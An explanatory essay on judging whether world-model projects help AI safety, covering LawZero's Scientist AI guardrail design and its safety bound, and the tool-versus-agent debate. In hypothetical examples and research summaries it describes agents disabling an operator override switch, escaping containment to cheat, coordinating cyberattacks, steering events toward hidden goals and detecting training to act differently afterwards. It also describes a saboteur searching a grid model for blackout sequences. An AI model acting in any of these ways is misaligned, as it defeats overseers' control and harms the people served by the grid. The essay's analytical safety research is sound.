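# Criteria for judging whether a world-model project is net positive for safety

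## World models and the idea of developing protective technology first

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Engineers build them so that a robot, a program or a human operator can find out what an action would do before taking it. The idea is older than artificial intelligence (AI). *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it.

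Several proposals for making AI safer depend on an accurate world model. Before an AI agent acts, a checking system would use the model to predict the result and block the action if that result is unacceptable. But the same predictions can help an agent, or a person directing one, cause a result that everyone else wants to prevent. So it is an open question whether any particular world-model project makes AI safer on balance.

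### World models, planners and policies

In mathematical terms a world model is an estimate of a conditional probability:

P(next state | state, action)

Suppose four identical lines carry 120 megawatts (MW) from a power station to a city. They share the load equally, so each carries 30 MW, and each can safely carry 50 MW. The state is the list of lines in service and the power on each. An action opens a switch and takes one line out of service. A world model of this network predicts that opening one switch leaves three lines at 40 MW each, which is safe. Opening a second leaves two lines at 60 MW each, which is over their limit, so protective equipment disconnects them and the city loses power.

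Researchers who study cascading blackouts use the same loop on larger networks. After some lines fail, the simulator used in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* (2026) recomputes the flows on the rest, and any line above its capacity fails next. This repeats until no more lines fail.

The prediction is a probability because descriptions of the network are seldom complete. *Beyond Static Graph World Models* (2026) uses a test environment in which each component's true limit is its rated capacity times a hidden safety factor between 1.1 and 1.4. A component above its true limit fails with a probability equal to the excess divided by that limit, capped at 1. For the two lines at 60 MW, a hidden factor of 1.1 gives a true limit of 55 MW, so each line has about a 9 per cent chance of failing at the next step. If either fails, the other must carry all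 120 MW and is certain to fail. If the factor is 1.4, the limit is 70 MW and neither line fails. An operator who knows only the rated capacity cannot tell which case applies, so a sound model has to allow for both.

Chaining one-step predictions produces a rollout, a forecast of a whole course of events. For two actions, with s for states and a for actions:

P(s₁, s₂ | s₀, a₁, a₂) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₂)

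A model can predict single steps well and still produce poor rollouts, because small errors compound. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the forecasts of a model that supports decisions to stay usable over many steps, obey the laws of the domain, and change in the right direction when the action changes. A network model that failed the last requirement would make the same forecast for the evening whether or not the operator opened the second switch.

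A planner is a procedure that searches a world model for actions likely to reach a goal. A grid operator and a saboteur can search the same world model, the operator for the switching sequence that minimizes P(blackout) and the saboteur for the one that maximizes it. With four lines, there are 12 ordered ways to open two switches, which a person could check by hand; with 1,000 lines, there are 999,000. Defenders have good reason to run the saboteur's search themselves, because they need to know which sequences to guard against. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) cites work from 2025 on this task of identifying vulnerable failure sequences in power grids.

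A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. "If any line carries more than 45 MW, start the reserve generator" is a policy. It contains no forecast, although a forecast may have shaped it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how developers train policies on imagined experience generated by a world model. The finished policy may never query the model again, but it can keep the regularities and biases it learned from it. Removing the world model from an agent after training may therefore remove less of the model's influence than it seems to.

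Chu and colleagues strictly separate a world model from the planners and policies that query it. On their account, a weather emulator can be a full world model with no planner attached. Zhang and colleagues, however, count "planners" that output actions as one type of world model, and they report that frontier systems increasingly combine simulation and control in a single network. Such a system has no separate component that only predicts.

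Unlike these components, a safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, or how improbable they must be. For the network, it might require that the probability of a blackout within an hour of any switching action stay below one in a million. A gatekeeper, the system that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions, needs a world model to supply that probability. The specification and the model can fail separately. A specification that only forbids overloaded lines would let an operator disconnect the only line to a village, since this wouldn't overload any line. Wang and colleagues point out that a plan that breaks no constraint inside the model can still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

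### The kinds of world model in 2026

Learned simulators are neural networks trained on video, sensor readings or the output of older simulators. The most visible ones generate scenes that a user can explore. Zhang and colleagues name World Labs' Marble and Tencent's HY-World 2.0 as examples (Fei-Fei Li, the chief executive of World Labs, co-wrote the brief). Such scenes can look right without obeying physics. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 kept a scene coherent for only a few minutes when it came out in 2025. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described a general-purpose model that supports reliable planning across varied real settings as a research frontier.

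Other learned simulators are narrower and predict quantities instead of pictures. One that closely fits the network example is the predictor in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026). It takes the state of a grid after a fault and a permitted remedial action, then forecasts which lines stay connected, which protective devices trip and the final risk. It learned the effects of actions from replays of the same fault under different interventions. A planner uses the predictor to compare candidate actions, carries out one in a simulated grid, observes the result and plans again. This substantially reduced cascades and final failures compared with doing nothing.

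Language models can also serve as world models, most often for computer use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an agent will observe after its next action in seven domains, including web search, command-line terminals, Android phones and desktop systems. Most of a screen stays the same after a click, so some developers have the model predict only the change. The web model in *DynaWeb* (2026) describes in words how a page will change, then applies that description to the old page, so a web agent can practise on imagined pages. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) takes a similar approach for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with a second stage that draws the resulting screenshot. However, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that such predictions added little for agents that already had tutorials.

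The choice of state limits which consequences a model can predict. In a grid control room, a language model of this sort might correctly predict that clicking "open switch" brings up a confirmation window, but it would have no basis for predicting a resulting blackout unless its description of the state included the grid's power flows.

People also write world models by hand, as equations or rules that others can check. Chu and colleagues include Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations among them, and the power-flow equations in the cascade simulator are another example. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. Whether that difference favours defence is a separate question. In practice, the two approaches support each other. The researchers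 who wrote the cascade simulator, for example, used it to generate training data for a neural network. Releasing a hand-written model may therefore help someone train a learned model that nobody can check.

### Differential technology development

Many people who work on AI safety judge projects by differential technology development, the principle of bringing protective technologies forward relative to the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks, and *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) goes through the original passage line by line. Bostrom started from the premise that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order they arrive.

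History gives the premise some support. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that none was completely effective. Bans worked better when the technology needed large and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when a single body made and enforced the decision. World models meet few of these conditions, since many firms want them and software is easy to copy. Nielsen nevertheless thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, noting that locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

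The order in which technologies arrive matters because a society can end up with the same set of them after very different amounts of harm. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination. There was no strong reason for it to come after long sea voyages, and if it had come before them, it would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. If the operators of the electricity network get a blackout-predicting model two years before saboteurs do, they can use the time to find the dangerous pair of switches and fit an interlock, a device that stops anyone from opening both. If the saboteurs get the model first, the network is exposed until the operators catch up.

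*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. The 2024 journal version renamed it "risk-sensitive innovation". Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three types that reduce risk. Bostrom's paper supplies a further, neutral category.

| Category | What it does | On the electricity network |
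|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | A tool that searches for switching sequences that black out a city |
| Risk-reducing: safety | Modifies a risky technology to make it less harmful | A built-in limit on which switches an AI controller can open |
| Risk-reducing: defensive | Lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is | Spare lines that keep the city supplied after an attack |
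| Risk-reducing: substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | A simple fixed-rule controller in place of a capable AI agent |
| Neutral | Advances offence and defence equally | A world model that both sides can use equally well |

A world model by itself looks neutral at first, and most of the disagreement is over what would change that classification. Bostrom made one exception for neutral advances, which he considered beneficial if a responsible country made them and so gained a lead over potential enemies. By the same reasoning, a network model that only the operator holds should be classified differently from one that anyone can download, even if the files are identical.

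The principle works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are protective. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that this is sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks prediction is easiest when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly. He thinks it is hardest for general-purpose technologies. He also describes a case in which foresight failed. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber.

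Nielsen also argues that a missile shield, though it seems defensive, may make a first strike more tempting to the country behind it. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, superintelligence because it might help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. He recommends that funders have independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reassess which technologies count as protective. That seems right for world models, because a warning tool could become a targeting tool if there is a change in who can use it or in what other software can do.

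### What "net positive" means

A project is net positive for safety if expected harm is lower with the project than without it. Adding up the project's good and bad uses does not establish this.

Suppose, for illustration, that without a network model the city faces a 10 per cent chance each year of an accidental blackout and a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate one, and that publishing the model changes these figures to 6 and 3 per cent. The expected number of blackouts falls from about 11 per century to 9. But a deliberate blackout can do more damage, because a saboteur can choose the coldest night of the year. If it does three times the damage of an accidental one, the expected damage per century rises from the equivalent of 13 accidental blackouts to 15, and publication does net harm. If another group would have published an equivalent model a year later anyway, the project's counterfactual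 effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, shrinks to roughly one year's worth of that harm.

Choosing the baseline therefore requires as much care as assessing the project. The grid researchers' comparison with doing nothing shows that their controller's interventions help. To learn the project's net effect, a funder would have to compare the controller with the tools that grid operators already use and those they would soon have had anyway.

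### Three harms that can move in different directions

"Safety" covers at least three harms, and one project can reduce one of them while it increases another.

Wrong predictions cause accidents when a person or an agent acts on them. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. Wang and colleagues propose counting an error as "decision-critical" only if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan ranks as safest. On the network, where the line's limit is 50 MW, a model that predicts 30 MW when the line will carry 40 is wrong by 10 MW, but no harm follows because both figures are under the limit. If the model predicts 48 MW and the true figure is 52, the error is only 4 MW, but it makes an action that trips the line look safe. A planner that compares thousands of options increases the danger because it tends to favour those for which the model's forecast is too optimistic.

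Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model that can navigate aid through a disaster zone can also guide a weapon through it. Better accuracy reduces accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Restricting access hinders saboteurs while denying the model to a small utility that might have used it to prevent an accident.

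Loss of control occurs when an AI agent pursues a goal that its operators did not intend and they cannot readily correct the agent. This can happen without anyone wishing harm. For example, an agent told to keep one data centre supplied at all costs might search the network model and find that the surest plan is to cut off a residential district and disable the remote switch that lets operators overrule it. The agent would probably fail if its model of the network were poor, but with an accurate model it could succeed unless a gatekeeper using an equally accurate model caught the plan first.

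## The view that a model which predicts but does not act makes AI safer

People who regard world models as safety equipment start from the gatekeeper's need for an accurate one. They also argue that a model can supply the needed predictions without having goals. If so, building one would strengthen the gatekeeper without directly strengthening the agent it checks.

### Why a safety guarantee needs a world model

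In 2024 a group of computer scientists including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio generalized this idea as "guaranteed safe AI". Its three parts are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof certificate showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and a small trusted program can check the certificate.

Some software can be proved correct without a description of the world around it. A programmer can define a correct sorting program by its input and output alone, since it only has to return the same items in order. Nobody can define a safe grid controller this way. The command "open switch 2" does no harm while all four lines are in service but can black out the city when one is already out. A proof about the controller's code could show that it never sends a certain command in a certain state, but proving that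 the city keeps its power also requires a description of the network.

The certificate is therefore only as good as that description. If the model gives each line a limit of 70 MW when the true limit is 50 MW, the verifier can issue a valid certificate for a controller that causes blackouts. The framework allows for world models and proofs of different strengths. It is also close to the aims of a British government programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out to use AI to help expand mathematical modelling and formal verification.

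Engineers can write a model of four power lines by hand, but not one of the surroundings of a general-purpose agent that writes emails, buys components and negotiates with people, so that world model would probably have to be learned. A learned model might have acquired goals during training, and if it understated the risk of plans that served those goals, the plans would pass the verifier and every later check.

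### Scientist AI: separating claims from facts

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is working on this problem with a design called Scientist AI. Bengio founded it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* He is concerned about agents that already misbehave. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

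*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. The design pursues intelligence and limits the other two. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They attribute "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, to present training methods, in which language models learn to imitate text by people who have goals and developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like.

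The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. Given a description of a state and an action, it can also estimate the probability of a result, so it is a very broad world model.

Before training, software sorts the data into two kinds of record. It records direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as "communication acts", which state that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset records only that the Society made this claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true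 is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability.

Suppose three maintenance reports give a power line's limit as 50 MW. A model that imitates text learns to write "50 MW". The Predictor should instead compare how likely the reports would be if the figure were right and if it were wrong. Say both possibilities are equally likely at first, and an engineer writes "50 MW" with probability 0.9 if the figure is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Three independent reports then give odds of 27 to 1 that the figure is right, or a probability of about 96 per cent. But if two of the engineers copied the first, their reports add no evidence and the probability is 75 per cent. Information about sources and dates helps the Predictor distinguish the two cases.

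This calculation is an example of Bayesian updating, and its result is called a posterior. For a statement y in a context x, the Predictor's target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong when the data are poor. A weaker definition would count an AI as honest whenever it believes what it states. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a risk attached to that definition, strategic delusion, in which a system satisfies the rule by coming to believe convenient falsehoods. A posterior target discourages this, because a convenient false belief is itself an error that training penalizes.

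For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over several sets of them. When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement that the claim is true, so that the Predictor is trained to judge facts from text.

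Sorting the records into facts and claims is harder than the examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories that people communicate as claims, yet their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Neither is a direct measurement or a theorem. Someone would have to decide many such cases, and if a mistaken claim were labeled a fact, the Predictor would receive it without a source whose reliability it could assess.

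### Training that ignores the consequences of a prediction

A predictor that can influence events can also be accurate by making its predictions come true. LawZero compares it to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

The proposed defence, consequence invariance, requires that nothing in training reward, penalize or rank a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, after release. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also restricts how developers choose a model to release, since they often save several versions and release the best. Choosing the version whose forecasts most often came true in use would favour versions whose forecasts helped cause the events they predicted. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow selection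 only on a dataset fixed in advance. Later events can be added, as ordinary records, to the dataset for a later training run.

A model that only makes predictions can still steer events if its forecasts influence them. In one example, a counter moves up or down one step at a time, and the chance of a step up equals whatever forecast the Predictor publishes, between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor with a hidden target of +10 could steer the counter there without making a bad forecast.

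A consequence-invariant Predictor could not steer towards +10. The set-up is the same if up and down are swapped, so the Predictor's forecasts at opposite positions must mirror each other. If it forecasts a step up with probability 0.7 at −5, it must forecast one with probability 0.3 at +5, whereas steering to +10 would require an upward push at both positions. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rule still permits a Predictor that steers towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They also impose the symmetry only on the training process, so the finished Predictor may still make errors that favour one direction.

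### The guardrail rule

A Predictor that doesn't weigh the consequences of its answers would answer dangerous questions as well as harmless ones. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 per cent. Before releasing this figure, ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The estimated probability of harm if the answer is released is 30 per cent, so the system withholds it.

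This check is the guardrail, LawZero's version of a gatekeeper. It can judge another AI's proposed actions in the same way. The rule uses log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

excess = logit P(harm | act) − logit P(harm | abstain)

A negative excess counts as zero. The guardrail blocks the action if the excess reaches a threshold, α, that the designers choose.

Suppose harm has probability 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.01 if it acts. The log-odds of harm are −6.91 and −4.60, so acting raises them by about 2.3. A guardrail with a threshold of 2 for this increase blocks the action, and one with a threshold of 2.5 allows it.

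Because the rule compares odds, it is stricter about rare harms than common ones. An action that raises the probability of harm from 10 to 20 per cent has an excess of 0.81. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would allow this action, which adds ten percentage points of risk, but block the earlier one, which adds 0.9. Designers who care about the total amount of harm would need a second limit.

Permitted risks can also accumulate. Five actions with an excess of 0.9 each would all pass a threshold of 1. If their effects add up, the total of 4.5 would raise a 0.1 per cent chance of harm to about 8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole course of a deployment. They suggest dividing it among individual releases but have not worked out how.

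Blocking an action also helps only if a safe alternative exists. When two power lines are already overloaded, a guardrail may correctly reject a bad repair plan and the city will still lose power. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, and accept that settings where it isn't need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that consistently understated harm would make it ineffective. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

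A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the designated harm by more than A_safe, compared with a system that always abstains. The proof groups all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the posterior. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound on that probability is 1, which rules out nothing.

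The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on whether these two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could harm its users only by influencing them gradually. To allow this harm, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

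The paper gives that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one misconception can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that had not learned that steady flattery can harm people might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one network in a thousand had that misconception, and it was enough to let the harm through, R_shell would be at least 0.001 however long the conversations were. The paper's appendix includes a similar caveat that the estimate weakens if many networks with the same loss make the same kind of harmful error.

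The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Training does seem unable to select Predictors for being harmful, but such accidents could still be common. For example, training might favour the blind spot about flattery because a network without it is more complicated.

| Assumption | Why the safety case needs it | Current support |
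|---|---|---|
| The prior and data are neutral | Someone could otherwise rig the data so that honest answers lead to harm | Assumed; deliberate attacks on the data are excluded |
| Training ignores consequences | Training could otherwise select Predictors that steer events | A design rule, hard to confirm from outside |
| R_shell is small | Dangerous Predictors must be rare to begin with | An informal argument about coordination |
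| C_bad is small | Training must not make them much more common | An informal argument about missing signals |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Even a perfect Predictor would otherwise be dangerous | Developers must check it for each use |

Researchers could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, and Bengio and colleagues recommend searching for such Predictors. Confirming that the value is small is much harder, because the most important bands contain accurate Predictors, which random starting settings almost never produce. Researchers therefore cannot simply draw a random sample and count the dangerous ones.

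The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as it would be if the posterior replaced the Predictor. However, this result is of little help in judging the imperfect Predictors that developers would actually use.

### Objections and replies

Many safety researchers expect a capable system with a lasting goal to seek power and resist shutdown, since both are useful for almost any goal. Accurate prediction might be such a goal, and a Predictor that had it could try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues answer that training scores the Predictor against a fixed dataset, which nothing it does later can change. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long-running scheme harder to carry out. This is a good answer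 to the worry that training would reward such a scheme. A goal could still arise by chance inside the network, and they respond to that possibility by claiming that dangerous Predictors are rare.

Another objection comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. A Predictor might internally represent a danger and still return a low probability of harm. To address this, Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer, which has to state its reasons in sentences. The Predictor assigns a probability to each sentence, and training penalizes probabilities that contradict one another. A wrongly low estimate would then need a coherent set of false reasons. They concede that this works only for knowledge the system can express in words. That limit matters because a guardrail is most valuable for dangers that people would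 overlook, and some of those may be hard to put into words.

It is also unclear whether the distinction between claims and facts will work in subjects such as politics or business, where the data contain few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain what many people say in different places, and a model that uses the fact needs less information than one that treats each remark separately. They call this an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when researchers paraphrase or translate a question.

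Exact Bayesian inference on this scale is impossible, so any real Predictor will be an approximation. Bengio and colleagues correctly note that approximation errors do not by themselves lead the Predictor to steer events. To handle these errors, they propose leaving wide safety margins and having the system abstain when uncertainty is large, but a guardrail that abstains too often will be of little use to the people meant to install it.

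Finally, a system that only predicts might lose out commercially to agents that run experiments and use tools. The reply is that separate, auditable code can act while the Predictor checks each step. This could make the system competitive, but the combined system is then an agent, and the theorem covers only the Predictor.

### What the safety case excludes

The bound covers only one of the three kinds of harm, loss of control, and only when the Predictor itself causes it. Bengio and colleagues exclude cases where people deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm. The guardrail may well stop the user who asks about toxins, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and someone who obtained the Predictor without the scaffold would get the 55 per cent answer.

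The bound also doesn't cover mistakes caused by gaps in the data, because the paper measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what really happens. Suppose two power lines depend on the same faulty relay and nothing in the dataset reveals it. The posterior and the Predictor both give a low probability of a blackout, so the guardrail approves a plan that causes one, yet the Predictor doesn't count as dangerous under the paper's definition.

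The argument also does not cover agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. It leaves the definition of harm to the designers. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition robust enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Their proposal needs a less robust definition because it affects only the guardrail and is not a training target.

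LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports this for hidden goals, since the errors that would conceal a harmful plan are also prediction errors, but not for misuse, where greater accuracy can help someone who intends harm.

### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero has not published results from a trained Predictor. The July 2026 paper sets requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it and reports no experiments. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed mainly conceptual papers, along with one experiment on existing language models.

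In that experiment, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues switched off some of the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a particular sentence. They then asked the models to identify the disturbed sentence, and the models could do so, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also switch off some of a model's activity during training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. Such a model might behave well in training and differently afterwards. This gives some reason to want a safety case that does not depend on behavioural tests alone, but the Predictor would also be a neural network and might have the same ability.

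LawZero now has the means to attempt a full system. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant reports that the first working products are due in 2027 and that Scientist AI will start as a guardrail on other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini.

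The full design requires training the Predictor from scratch on sorted data, because a pre-trained language model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest an easier experiment, which is to fine-tune an existing language model with their data and training objective, then compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. This could show fairly soon whether separating claims from facts improves a model's judgement, but it would not determine the values of R_shell or C_bad.

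## The view that better prediction is a capability whoever builds it

Turning a predictor into a planner takes very little extra code. A saboteur's program that queried the model 1,000 times a second could check all 999,000 ordered pairs of switches on a 1,000-line network in about 17 minutes. Longer sequences are much harder to search, but the model itself does not have to change. People who take this view conclude that an accurate world model mainly strengthens agents, whatever its builders intend.

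### The incentive to replace advice with action

The classic statement of this view is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" gives information to people, who decide what to do with it, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed Google Maps as a model for what advanced AI could be. Karnofsky said such software first calculates which action would best achieve an aim, then either displays the result, as a tool, or carries out the action, as an agent. He found this reassuring because programmers can choose to have the software only display the result. But a customer who receives the result can just as easily add code that carries out the action.

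Whether customers will do so depends partly on how much the human step slows them down. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed. Suppose that on the electricity network a forecast takes nine minutes and an operator takes one minute to approve the recommended switching. If a better model cuts the forecast to one second, the operator accounts for 60 of the remaining 61 seconds, and removing her would make the response 61 times as fast. Better prediction therefore increases the incentive to remove the person.

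This step of the argument is convincing where events happen faster than people can respond. Power networks, for example, already have protective equipment that disconnects an overloaded line without human approval. The step is weaker where the action is slow, since a company planning a new power line over five years gains nothing by saving a minute of review.

Branwen also argues that human checking loses its value as software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. However, a chess program has complete information about the position. A model's description of a power grid may omit a village that the operator knows depends on one line, so the operator's check can stay useful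 for longer than a grandmaster's.

The claim that users want agents now needs little defence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book on the dangers of advanced AI, attributes the laboratories' work on agents to plain business sense.

### Whether acting also improves prediction

Branwen's other main claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at prediction. Part of the argument is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should match or beat the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also leaves out that agents can be harder to build and need far more computation to train, which Branwen accepts.

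The rest of the argument is about data. Suppose an engineer knows that a line trips at some load between 0 and 100 MW and wants to find the limit to within 0.1 MW. If she can choose each test load, she can start at 50 MW and halve the remaining range each time, which takes 10 tests. If the loads arrive at random, she would need on the order of 1,000. On simple problems like this, a learner that chooses its data needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, while one that doesn't needs a number proportional to 1/ε.

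That is a large advantage, but every test above the limit trips a real power line. AlphaGo, the Go program Branwen uses as an example, did not have this problem. It first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. The rules of Go amount to an exact world model, so AlphaGo could lose any number of games without harming anyone. An agent that learns about power networks this way would need a good simulator, which gives its developers another reason to want a world model.

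Many of Branwen's other examples are actions only in a weak sense, such as a neural network choosing which part of an image to process or which example to train on next. These choices can improve a system that still only answers questions, so they don't show that a good forecaster has to act on the world.

Language models are also evidence against this part of the essay, since they get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text. But this is hardly reassuring about world models, because if most of the intelligence lies in the predictor, anyone who supplies an accurate one has supplied the hardest part of an agent.

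### Whether rules can keep advice competitive

Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. He also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will still win out economically.

A utility that obeys the law would keep an advice-only system as long as

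extra value of acting < extra legal cost of acting

where the legal cost includes certification, insurance and expected damages. If automatic switching is worth $5 million a year more than advice but adds $8 million in legal costs, the operators keep their jobs. A better model would change both sides of this comparison. Acting becomes more valuable, and because accidents become rarer, expected damages fall. Liability alone may therefore protect advice-only systems just while the models are poor.

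Direct requirements for human control can last longer. Branwen attributes most airline accidents to human error and doubts that a pilot who oversees an autopilot adds to safety, yet airlines still fly with pilots. These requirements can also become a formality. Branwen reports that operational pressure in the American drone programme was slowly leading human overseers to approve decisions without scrutiny.

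For world models, many of the relevant rules are still proposals. Zhang and colleagues recommend stricter requirements the closer a system comes to physical action, including a time-stamped record of its perceptions, inferred states and actions. Such rules would put the extra compliance costs on acting, which the reply depends on. But Zhang and colleagues also consider a rigid rulebook premature, and they expect harm to be harder to trace to one cause when a machine acts on a learned model of its surroundings. If courts cannot decide whether the developer, the operator or the sensor manufacturer was at fault, expected damages will be low and advice will lose much of its legal advantage over action. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that existing certification regimes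 for aviation, medical devices and nuclear power each address some of the relevant issues.

Liability also deters only those a court can reach. A utility would pay for a blackout its software caused, but a saboteur or foreign army that caused one would not. The regulatory reply therefore addresses accidents fairly well but misuse poorly.

### What the builders say their models are for

The incentive argument predicts that builders will aim at action. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, included it in his design from the start. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture of six modules. An "actor" proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives a number for the agent's "discomfort". In simplified form, the actor looks for the actions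 that

minimize C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

where C is the cost of each predicted state. The agent then carries out the first action and can repeat the process. One part of the cost is hard-wired and can penalize breaches of behavioural rules. The safety specification therefore sits inside the agent, and the same world model serves both the plan and the check. LeCun's position paper of that year gave its purpose as constructing "autonomous intelligent agents", in the abstract reproduced by Benzon, in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

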